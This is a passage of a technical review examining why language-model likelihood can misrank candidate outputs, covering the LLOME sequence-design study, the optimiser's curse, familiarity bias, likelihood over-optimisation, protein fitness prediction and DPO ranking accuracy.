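4. The model refines the 200 best sequences in its training data. For each one, it makes ten samples, and the likeliest of the ten becomes the input for the next step. This goes on for ten steps at each of six temperatures, with a separate run of greedy decoding.
5. A filter removes duplicates and unlikely candidates and leaves at most 2,000.
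6. The oracle scores these, and they provide the training data for the next round, which begins again at step 2.

Step 4 produces up to 610 outputs per starting sequence (600 samples and ten greedy outputs), or 122,000 in all. The oracle scores fewer than 2% of them. Most of the selection is based on likelihood, which is used in two ways.

During refinement, the system compares ten answers to one input. This is within-prompt ranking, and each choice determines what the model works on next. (As printed, the pseudocode computes the likelihoods given the original starting sequence, not the current input. That may be a slip of notation, but if it is accurate, it favours samples that stay close to the start.)

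The filter, by contrast, applies one likelihood threshold to outputs from many inputs. Likelihoods may not be comparable across inputs, even if the model ranks the answers to each input perfectly. The filter then picks at random from the outputs that meet the threshold, rather than choosing the most likely. LLOME can therefore work well even if likelihood doesn't indicate which of two fairly likely candidates is better.

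The filter also limits the share of infeasible sequences, and the pseudocode uses the oracle's scores to identify them. A laboratory would have to identify them by experiment, so a real version of LLOME would need either more tests or a filter that relies on likelihood alone.

### Three ways to train the model

Chen and colleagues compared three training objectives in step 3.

SFT trains the model to write the better sequence of each pair when given the worse one. All improvements count the same, whether the gain is 0.008 or 0.25.

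DPO adds to each pair a third sequence that is also close to the input but scores no higher than it. The model learns to prefer the improved sequence to this third one. Again, the size of the improvement does not affect training.

MargE, short for Margin-Aligned Expectation, is the objective that Chen and colleagues designed to use the size of the gain. They define the reward for turning x into y as

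$$r(x,y) = \max\bigl(0,\; f(y) - f(x)\bigr)$$

and count infeasible sequences as 0. An exact copy of the input therefore earns nothing. MargE aims at the exponential-reward distribution, but with the length-normalised likelihood. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\left(\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|} - r(x,y)\right) - \lambda\,\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right]$$

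where p is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, and |y| is the number of tokens. The ratio in front corrects for the fact that the outputs come from the frozen copy. The first part of the loss lowers the probability of outputs that are likelier than their reward warrants and raises the probability of those that are less likely than it warrants. The last term is the SFT loss per token, and λ sets its weight.

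Chen and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.2 to 10 and chose 10. No reward exceeds 1, so the SFT term probably has most of the weight, which may be one reason the SFT and MargE models behaved so similarly.

The training data also limit MargE. It uses the same pairs as SFT, and the second sequence in each pair is better than the first, so every reward in training is positive, never zero. Only DPO trains on sequences that fail to improve on the input.

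### Likelihood against regret and reward

LLOME did well as an optimiser. It reached much lower regret than the genetic algorithm with all three objectives, and with MargE it found a perfect sequence within 24,000 oracle calls, including the 10,000 for the starting data. In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues also compared it with LaMBO-2, a much smaller model built for sequence design. LLOME matched or beat LaMBO-2 on moderately difficult functions, but they conclude that specialised methods remain competitive and have less overhead.

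Chen and colleagues found that likelihood selects good candidates but often misses the best. They compared its selections only with the oracle's, not with random ones. A random selection of 2,000 from 122,000 candidates has an 81% chance of including at least one of the best hundred, so the lowest regret in a selection that large can look good even if the selector is no better than chance.

The calibration curves are more informative, and they differ by training method:

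| Training | Calibration curves | Sequences generated |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Regret falls and reward rises steadily with likelihood | Fewest beyond the training range; a growing share infeasible |
| SFT | Likelihood is generally higher where regret is lower, but reward falls above a likelihood of about 0.7 | Varied, and mostly feasible after an early dip |
| MargE | Much like SFT | Much like SFT, and the first to include a perfect sequence |

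The DPO model has the tidiest curves, but it was also tested on the easiest sequences. Each curve covers only the sequences that the model itself generated, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, the DPO model generated the fewest with a regret outside the range of its training data. The SFT and MargE models gave higher likelihoods to low-regret sequences than the DPO model did, and they earned a clearly higher average reward. A fair comparison of how well the three models rank sequences would have each of them score the same set.

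DPO's curves may also be steady because of its training data, a possibility Chen and colleagues do not discuss. DPO is the only objective that trains against outputs that fail to improve on the input. If high likelihood is misleading mainly for such outputs, DPO should be affected least.

The meaning of "0.7" on these curves is uncertain. Chen and colleagues define likelihood as the product of the token probabilities, but MargE uses the length-normalised form, and they do not say which form the curves use. The choice hardly affects the order of the candidates, since all of the sequences have 32 symbols and therefore nearly the same number of tokens, but it greatly affects how to interpret the values.

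The model writes a sequence as a bracketed, comma-separated list of numbers, which is about 65 tokens long if each number and punctuation mark is one token. At a length-normalised likelihood of 0.7, the whole output would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, which would not be unusual. Brackets and commas are almost certain, so the model would give the average number a probability of only about 0.48.

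A raw likelihood of 0.7 would be extremely high, because the model would have to put 70% of its probability on one exact sequence, with an average of 0.995 per token. No prompt can have two different outputs with likelihoods above 0.5, so every distinct output in the region where reward falls would belong to a different prompt. The fall would then reflect only differences between prompts and would provide no evidence about choosing among several answers to the same prompt.

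Chen and colleagues also varied when training switched from SFT to MargE over ten rounds. One round of SFT followed by nine of MargE gave the best calibration curve and was the only schedule that found a perfect sequence. Switching partway through gave the worst results, perhaps because the two losses push the model in conflicting directions. The best schedule is already the default for LLOME with MargE, so it is the same one that produced the fall above 0.7. Here too, each schedule's curve covers a different set of sequences.

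### Extrapolation as the explanation

Chen and colleagues reason that the outputs with likelihoods above 0.7 also have the lowest regret. The best of these outputs score higher than the model's training sequences, so they hypothesize that the model may become increasingly miscalibrated as its outputs move beyond the training distribution. They do not test this separately.

Other results show that the model's skill does have limits outside its training data. When it edits ten or more positions, which is more than in any training example, under 20% of the resulting sequences are feasible. Ten scattered changes create up to 20 new pairs of neighbours, and a single forbidden pair makes the whole sequence infeasible. Even if each new pair had a 92% chance of being allowed, only about 19% of sequences with 20 new pairs would be feasible.

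The first few refinement steps often lowered the regret considerably, but later steps seldom helped until the model had trained on new oracle scores.

These findings are not direct evidence about the fall in reward, because a sequence can be "beyond the training distribution" in its score or in its form. The hypothesis is about score, whereas the feasibility result is about form, since it concerns edits larger than any in training. An output that changes one symbol of an excellent input can score higher than anything in the training data and still look almost exactly like a training example. High-likelihood outputs are probably like this, because the model learned from pairs that share at least three quarters of their symbols. If so, their familiar form makes it less obvious that the model should misjudge them.

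### Near-copies as the explanation

At high likelihoods, regret is at its lowest, which is good, but reward is falling, which is bad. An output's reward equals the input's regret minus the output's regret if the output improves on the input, and zero otherwise. For a single input, average regret can therefore improve while average reward worsens only because of this floor at zero. If the floor is not the cause, the conflict must come from pooling inputs of different quality.

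Near-copies of good inputs would produce the observed pattern. An invented example with possible Ehrlich scores shows how:

| Likelihood | Input's score | Output's score | Regret | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last output is a near-copy of a good input sequence, so its regret is also low, but it receives no reward. Regret falls steadily down the table, while reward rises and then drops. A user who wants the best sequence would still be right to choose the likeliest, even though the model did not improve on the input.

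Even without copying, reward may fall at the highest likelihoods if the model gives higher likelihoods to its outputs for high-scoring inputs, because those inputs leave less room for improvement. An input that scores 0.75 can gain at most 0.25, however good the model is, whereas one that scores 0.14 can gain up to 0.86.

The training method makes near-copies of the input plausible. Suppose the model keeps each input symbol with 90% probability and divides the other 10% equally among the 31 alternatives. A typical sample then changes about three positions, but the single most probable output is an exact copy, with a probability of 0.9³² ≈ 3.4%. The most likely of ten samples is always the one with the fewest changes, and there is a 29% chance that it is an exact copy. At a temperature of 0.6, the lowest that LLOME normally uses, 92% of samples would be exact copies, and greedy decoding would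 always produce one.

LLOME contains a safeguard against this kind of behaviour. When a round's outputs differ from their inputs in fewer than 7.5% of positions on average, which is between two and three symbols, the system adds 0.6 to all sampling temperatures for the next round. It adds less when the difference is somewhat larger. Chen and colleagues give the reason that outputs tend to become less diverse as training goes on. We can't tell from the rule how often this happened.

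Near-copies would also help explain why refinement stalls. If the most likely of ten samples barely differs from the input, the next step starts from almost the same sequence.

Some of the evidence counts against near-copying. The SFT and MargE models produced a larger share of unique sequences than the genetic algorithm did, and the first refinement steps improved the scores, so the models were not just copying. All of the training pairs are improvements, which should teach a model to change something. Small edits can also be the right ones, especially near the optimum, where a sequence may need only one symbol changed. Near-copying and extrapolation both remain conjectures without the edit distances of the outputs above 0.7.

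### An experiment that could decide

Since the oracle is a formula, a computer could easily run a decisive experiment. The software library poli implements Ehrlich functions. One could take 200 inputs of varying quality, draw 1,000 outputs for each at temperature 1, and record each output's likelihood, score and number of changed positions. That would take 200,000 oracle calls, far more than any laboratory could replace with physical measurements.

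The analysis would compare outputs only if they come from the same input and change the same number of positions. This controls for differences in how much each input can be improved and for any tendency of likelihood to favor small edits. If reward still falls at high likelihoods, the model's likelihoods are ranking the sequences themselves incorrectly.

Testing the hypothesis about training data requires a second model. It would train in the same way, but on data without any sequence that scores above, say, 0.3. Both models would then rate the same outputs, so that a change in the curve could not come from a change in what they generate. The possible explanations predict different results:

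| Explanation | Same input, same number of changes | Second model, trained only on scores up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration beyond the training data | The fall remains | The fall begins at a lower score |
| Near-copies | The fall disappears | The fall stays with the smallest edits |
| Less room for improvement | The fall disappears | The fall stays with the best inputs |

More than one explanation may be correct, in which case the fall would shrink in the first test without disappearing.

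The answer would affect what a designer should do. If near-copies cause the errors, the system could easily detect them without an oracle, by counting the changed positions, and discard them or stop using them as inputs. If the model misjudges sequences because they are better than anything it has seen, no such check will find the errors, and the designer has to score some of these sequences with the oracle before trusting the model's ranking of them.

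## Why overconfidence appears beyond the training data

Nobody has established why reward fell above a likelihood of 0.7 in the sequence-design study. Overconfidence beyond the training data is a plausible cause, because at least four mechanisms can produce it. The training loss leaves many probabilities there undetermined. Likelihood reflects how familiar an output is, which can differ from its quality. Picking the top of any noisy ranking favours candidates whose scores are too high. A search that maximises likelihood can find text that is very probable but worthless. The evidence for these mechanisms varies in strength, and they predict different kinds of error.

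### What the training loss leaves open

Pretraining and SFT both minimise an average over the training examples, so a pair that isn't in the data contributes nothing to the loss. Two models that agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

For a prompt in the training data, the loss restricts the other outputs a little, because probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model gives the training answer a probability of 0.97. All other outputs share the remaining 0.03, so none of them can outrank the training answer. But the loss doesn't depend on how the 0.03 is divided. One model might give 0.029 to a better answer that isn't in the data and 0.001 to a bad one, while another model does the reverse. Both have a loss of −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03 on this example, but they rank those two answers in opposite orders. For a prompt outside the training data, the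 loss doesn't impose even this cap, so a model could give 0.97 to a wrong answer without any effect on its loss.

This trivial proof shows only that the loss permits bad rankings outside the data, not that training produces them. A network that has learned to translate one sentence usually translates similar sentences well. The proof also doesn't establish the direction of the errors, since an unconstrained probability could be too low as easily as too high.

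In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news. When they gave it CNN articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Nothing in the fine-tuning data had taught the model that this is a bad summary of a CNN article. It is also a stock phrase, which may be why the model produced it rather than another wrong summary.

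### Likelihood measures familiarity

Likelihoods reflect how text usually continues, so a common phrase in the wrong place can get a higher likelihood than a correct answer that nobody has written before.

Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are a convenient way to test this. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that the correct answer can be any string, so researchers can vary its probability without changing the decoding procedure.

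In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode text with each letter shifted by 13 places. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Its mistakes could be fluent. One test sentence used a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer on the internet than a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

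The same pattern appeared in a model newer than GPT-4. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

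*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) compared English words with random strings. The table shows how often GPT-4o decoded each type correctly when allowed to write out its working. Each figure comes from 25 texts.

| Shift | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Lack of knowledge of the procedure does not explain why GPT-4o failed to write down the improbable result. In separate tests, it wrote correct tables of letter substitutions for both kinds of text, and its decoding programs gave the right output for both.

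None of these models is current, so their accuracies are out of date. The accuracies are also only indirect evidence about ranking. A model that writes a fluent wrong answer probably gave it a higher likelihood than the strange right one, but these experiments did not compare the two.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 35 base models rate a sentence describing a possible event as more probable than one describing an impossible event, when the two sentences differ by one word. Models usually did so when the possible event was also typical. The hardest pairs set an unusual but possible event against an impossible one whose key word fits the topic. For example, a car gets a parking ticket from either "the explorer" (possible) or "the brake" (impossible, but related to cars). On these pairs, every model tested rated the impossible sentence as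 more probable at least half the time.

Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which include the one used in the sequence-design study, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and throughout training. The models improved with training on most comparisons, but on the hardest pairs they never rose above chance, and the larger ones if anything got worse.

This directly measures how likelihood ranks two outputs in the same context, but it covers only 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs per comparison. It also tests only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living thing can do. Within those limits, the cause is fairly clear. In the English data, a word's relatedness to the context, the typicality of the event and the frequency of the word each affected which sentence received the higher likelihood, even after accounting for the other two.

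Two papers found related biases using other methods. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) found that models asked for candidate answers tend to name popular ones earlier, although popularity did not correlate significantly with how plausible the answers were. Naming order is not a likelihood, but it suggests that models produce familiar answers more readily. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about sentences while doing a second task. For questions whose correct answer was yes, the second task reduced accuracy particularly on implausible sentences, as one would expect if models fall back on what usually happens.

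Familiarity explains only overconfidence in outputs that look ordinary in themselves, like the copyright notice or the sentence about the apocalypse, but whose combination with the prompt lies outside the training data. An output that looks strange in itself should get a low likelihood, so if strange outputs rank at the top, there must be another cause.

### Selecting the maximum selects errors

One possible explanation is the optimiser's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out no better than its estimate, and usually worse.

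Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option i and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than i′, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than i*. The last expression is the error in the estimate for i′, which averages zero. Therefore the first expression, the amount by which the chosen option is overrated, must average zero or more.

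The effect grows with the number of options. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overrated by 0.85 on average with three options, 1.54 with ten and about 3.2 with a thousand. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper printed 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation.)

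Shared errors also reduce how much the winner is overrated on average. Suppose two equally good options are each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overestimated, and the winner is then overrated. If the errors always match, that chance falls to 50%, and the winner's estimate is correct on average. When a model ranks answers to the same prompt, it may overrate all of them because the question is peculiar, but only errors that differ between the answers can distort their order.

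The curse alone does not put the wrong candidate first. If quality and errors are normally distributed and the errors are equally large for all candidates, the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected quality, even though it is worse than its score suggests. A calibration curve bends down at the top only if the errors are larger for some candidates than for others.

In an invented example, candidates' quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each candidate's score is its quality plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 90% of candidates that resemble the training data and 2 for the 10% that don't. Both groups have the same average quality, and the noise averages zero in both.

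With normal distributions, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is s/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This gives 0.8s for familiar candidates and 0.2s for unfamiliar ones. A familiar candidate with a score of 3 is probably very good, while the same score for an unfamiliar candidate is probably mostly noise.

The mix of candidates also changes with the score. The standard deviation of scores is √1.25 ≈ 1.12 for familiar candidates and √5 ≈ 2.24 for unfamiliar ones. A score of 4 is therefore 3.6 standard deviations above average for a familiar candidate but only 1.8 for an unfamiliar one. The two densities give odds of $e^{0.3s^2}/18$ that a candidate with score s is unfamiliar.

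| Score | Expected quality if familiar | Expected quality if unfamiliar | Share unfamiliar | Expected quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 45% | 1.59 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 87% | 1.11 |

At a score of 3, for instance, the overall figure is 0.55 × 2.4 + 0.45 × 0.6 ≈ 1.59. Both groups have curves that rise all the way, yet the combined curve peaks at a score of about 2.7 and then falls, because the unfamiliar candidates take over. (Beyond a score of about 4.5, nearly all candidates are unfamiliar and the curve slowly rises again.)

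Only about 0.4% of candidates score above 4, but best-of-N selection by score will usually pick one if N is large enough. The next table shows the average quality of the selected candidate, first with the mixture above and then with familiar candidates only.

| Number of candidates | 10% unfamiliar | All familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Each tenfold increase in sampling clearly improves the top-ranked candidate when all the candidates are familiar. If one in ten is unfamiliar, the improvement almost disappears, and going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes the top-ranked candidate worse.

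The theorem and the arithmetic are certain, but it is a conjecture that a language model's likelihoods have larger errors for unfamiliar outputs without being generally lower for them. If likelihood mostly tracks familiarity, unfamiliar candidates would tend to get lower likelihoods, and fewer of them would reach the top. The balance between the lower likelihoods and the larger errors presumably differs from task to task. It can be measured by scoring a sample of familiar and unfamiliar outputs with the oracle and comparing the average and spread of their quality at each level of likelihood.

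### When a search aims at likelihood itself

A search can exploit systematic errors as well as random ones. Some kinds of text reliably get a high likelihood however bad they are, and a strong enough search will find them.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) deliberately ran such a search in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia passages and trained it by reinforcement learning to continue them. The reward was the continuation's length-normalised log-likelihood under a frozen copy of the original model. It included no human preferences or measure of quality, so the experiment isolates the effect of optimising likelihood alone.

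The trained model assigned its own 300-token continuations an average log-likelihood of −0.19 per token, higher than it assigned the human-written continuations from Wikipedia. But its continuations were repetitive, unnatural and much worse than the Wikipedia text.

Repetition raises the average log-probability per token because, after several copies of a sentence, a model assigns each word in the next copy a probability close to 1. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a typical average of −2.8. If 14 copies follow and the model predicts them almost perfectly, the average over all 300 tokens is about −0.19.

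Rita and colleagues also tried a reward that is highest when the continuation is exactly as likely as the human one. This kept the average likelihood within 1% of the human level. The text was correct, and a larger language model rated it as more natural than the untrained model's text (0.32 against 0.20). Since the same training method and likelihoods produced sensible text with a different target, rewarding ever higher likelihood appears to have caused the damage.

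Protein models have the same weakness. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) examined the sequences that the protein model ESM2 scored highest and found that those with repeated motifs get anomalously high likelihoods. Models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, were particularly prone to this. Repetition makes a sequence easy to predict, whether or not the protein works.

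Measurements therefore show that loopholes exist for both text and proteins. It is less certain how much they matter for best-of-N, because reinforcement learning is a far stronger search than best-of-N. A 300-token output with an average log-likelihood of −0.19 per token has a total log-likelihood of −57, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. Many different repetitive texts may reach that level, but a thousand ordinary samples might well include none of them. The risk is greater at low temperatures, with methods that search for likely outputs step by step, and for short sequences, where a few repeated symbols are enough.

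### Summaries and translations of unfamiliar texts

The evidence so far covers each mechanism separately, but Ren and colleagues measured their combined effect on ordinary tasks. They tested how well likelihood predicts quality as the input moves away from the training data. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC articles, and crowdworkers rated 100 of its summaries for each of four sources of text on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with perplexity, which falls as length-normalised likelihood rises.

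The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. Positive values mean that summaries with higher likelihood tended to get better ratings.

| Source | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| BBC news, as in training | 0.256 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.186 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.081 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.068 |
| All four together | 0.300 |

Likelihood predicts quality less well the further the source is from BBC news. With 100 summaries per source, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 if likelihood and quality were unrelated, so the two lowest values are compatible with no relationship. The drop from BBC news to chat dialogues is about twice its standard error, so it is likely but not certain to be real.

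The last row is the highest because it pools news and chat. Likelihood helps to tell the two apart, and the model summarises news better than chat.

The pattern was weaker in translation. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French model mainly on news and parliamentary-style text of the kind used in translation contests, and measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric. On held-out data of the same kind, τ was 0.309. It fell to between 0.22 and 0.23 for medical texts, the Koran, software texts and film subtitles, but was higher for noisy Reddit comments (0.341) and legal texts (0.389). The legal texts share much of their vocabulary with the training data, which may explain their higher τ, but the Reddit comments are an exception to the pattern.

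A lower correlation shows that likelihood has become less informative, as larger errors for unfamiliar inputs would cause. It doesn't show overconfidence, because errors in either direction weaken a correlation. Testing for overconfidence requires comparing the levels of likelihood. Film subtitles were among the worst-translated texts in the test, yet a random subtitle translation had a lower perplexity than a random in-domain one 64% of the time. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles also had a lower perplexity than those of BBC articles more than half the time. Translations of the Koran and Reddit comments were poor too, but the model rated them as less likely than in-domain translations.

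Overconfidence under shift has thus been measured, but it isn't universal. The experiment can't show which mechanism causes it. Unfamiliar texts may also be harder, and likelihood tends to track correctness less well on tasks where a model is less accurate. Ren and colleagues took one output per input, so their results concern how well likelihood separates easy inputs from hard ones, not how well it ranks several answers to the same input.

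### Protein likelihood and measured fitness

Proteins offer a test closer to choosing among candidates, because researchers compare many variants of the same protein. Laboratory measurements are scarce, so biologists often use a protein model's likelihood to predict which variants will work. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (2025) calls this a popular alternative to learning from a few measurements. The standard way to check the predictions is a deep mutational scan. As *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) describes it, a large population of variants goes through selection, those that function well become more common, and researchers estimate each variant's fitness from the change in its numbers. They then compute the rank correlation between fitness and likelihood.

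*ProGen2* (2022) reports that in such tests the correlation between likelihood and fitness, averaged over many data sets, rose with model size up to 764 million parameters and then fell, although the larger models were better at predicting natural sequences. This surprising result makes more sense if likelihood measures how common a sequence is in nature, which depends on evolutionary history as well as on how well the protein works. If likelihood were a noisy estimate of fitness, the models that were better at predicting natural sequences should also have been better at predicting fitness. More training data of the same kind would not remove the difference between how common a sequence is and how well the protein works.

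However, most of these scans stay close to the training data. According to *ProGen2*, they mainly cover well-studied proteins with many natural relatives, and variants only one or two changes away from a natural sequence.

Scans of GB1, a small binding domain from a bacterial protein, go somewhat further and include variants with up to four changes. *ProtFIM* (2023) lists rank correlations between likelihood and fitness for eight models on different subsets of these variants. Four of the models show the range:

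| Model | Two to four changes | Exactly four changes | Fitter than the natural protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1v | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| ProGen2, 151 million parameters | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| ProGen2, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| ProtFIM | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

For most models, the correlation was higher among variants with four changes from the natural sequence than in the broader group. This is evidence against a simple rule that likelihood fails as outputs become less familiar, although four changes is a modest distance in a protein of about 56 amino acids. The choice of model mattered more than distance, and for the smallest ProGen2 model, the likelier variants were worse on average.

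The models do worst in the last column, where none of the eight had a correlation above 0.21 among variants fitter than the natural protein. This is partly statistical, because correlations shrink when the data cover a narrow range of fitness. But a designer who wants to improve on the natural protein has to choose among these variants. The models can help designers avoid broken proteins, but they are of little use for finding the best one.

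### Good outputs with low likelihood

The same mechanisms can also make a model underrate good outputs. If likelihood measures familiarity, a correct but unusual answer tends to score lower than an equally correct familiar one. Examples include the explorer who hands out parking tickets, the correct decoding of a random string, and the fast programs that likelihood ranked below ordinary ones.

Noise has this effect even without any bias against the unfamiliar. In the invented example with two groups, a candidate whose quality is 2 is in the top 2 or 3%. Its chance of scoring below average is about 1 in 30,000 if it is familiar, but 16% if it is unfamiliar.

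Musawi and Lu found a similar failure in reasoning models. When Alibaba's QwQ-32B decoded random strings, its written reasoning often expressed doubt about its answer because the result was not English. It frequently ran out of tokens before giving a final answer, and it got none of these items right. DeepSeek's R1 solved the one such item it was given, but only after repeatedly questioning the answer because it made no sense in English. This is only an analogy to likelihood ranking, since the doubt appeared in the models' written reasoning and not in a likelihood score. But it shows that a model can reach the right answer and then treat its strangeness as a sign of error.

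Underrated outputs are harder to notice than overrated ones, because the oracle scores only the candidates that the model ranks highly by likelihood. If the model then trains on those scored candidates, as in the sequence-design system, the new data will again lack the good outputs it wrongly ranked low, so training on that data won't correct the error.

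## How the training method changes the ranking

Further training can correct a wrong ranking only if the objective compares the outputs concerned. Supervised fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the example answers without comparing outputs, so it doesn't constrain how the model ranks all other outputs against each other.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on good answers improves how a model ranks answers. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in a preference data set in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood. Fine-tuning several pretrained models on the preferred answers hardly raised it. This did not surprise them, because such training never shows the model that the other answer is worse.

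### DPO and the reference model

DPO does compare the two answers, but only relative to its reference model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant, 0.1 in the examples below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.08, and training lowers these to 0.05 and 0.01. The preferred answer has lost half its probability and the rejected one seven eighths, so the bracket rises from 0 to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Together the two answers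 had 18% of the probability and now have 6%. The other 12 points have gone to outputs that do not appear in the loss at all.

The DPO loss can also fall a long way without correcting the order of the two answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-likelihood of −100 and the rejected one −80, and training changes these to −95 and −85. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but the rejected answer is still e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that the trained model orders the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the rejected answer's log-likelihood minus the preferred answer's under the reference model. Here c is 20, so the loss would have to fall to 0.127.

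Even perfect training might leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer. At the optimum, the likelihood of the preferred answer $y_w$ divided by that of the rejected answer equals the same ratio under the reference model times (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. If 80% of raters prefer it and β is 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the reference model makes the rejected answer e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as $y_w$, the rejected answer would stay ahead.

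Actual models rank answers much less accurately than this limit allows. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four chat models of about 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, on the preference data set AlpacaFarm. Ranking accuracy was 40 to 42% for raw likelihood and 53 to 54% for length-normalised likelihood, which is little better than chance. With perfect training and a typical β, the raw figures would have been 93 to 99%. The raw scores are probably below 50% because raters tend to prefer longer answers, which raw likelihood penalises.

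They also tracked how three models ranked response pairs during DPO training on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, the model from the sequence-design study, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. It mostly widened the gap in pairs already in the right order.

These pairs come from fixed data sets, so they include answers that the model itself might never generate. Best-of-N ranks the model's own samples, and ranking accuracy on those may be higher or lower. Higher ranking accuracy also doesn't guarantee better outputs. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers, but later that rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

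### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. They produced it even with one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They trained three models with SFT on the preferred tokens, then with DPO to prefer one token to another. The table shows some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

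| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

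Across all the reported pairs, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When that probability moves to another spelling of the same word, the answer keeps its meaning, even though the exact string becomes much less likely. But when the two tokens in a pair had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

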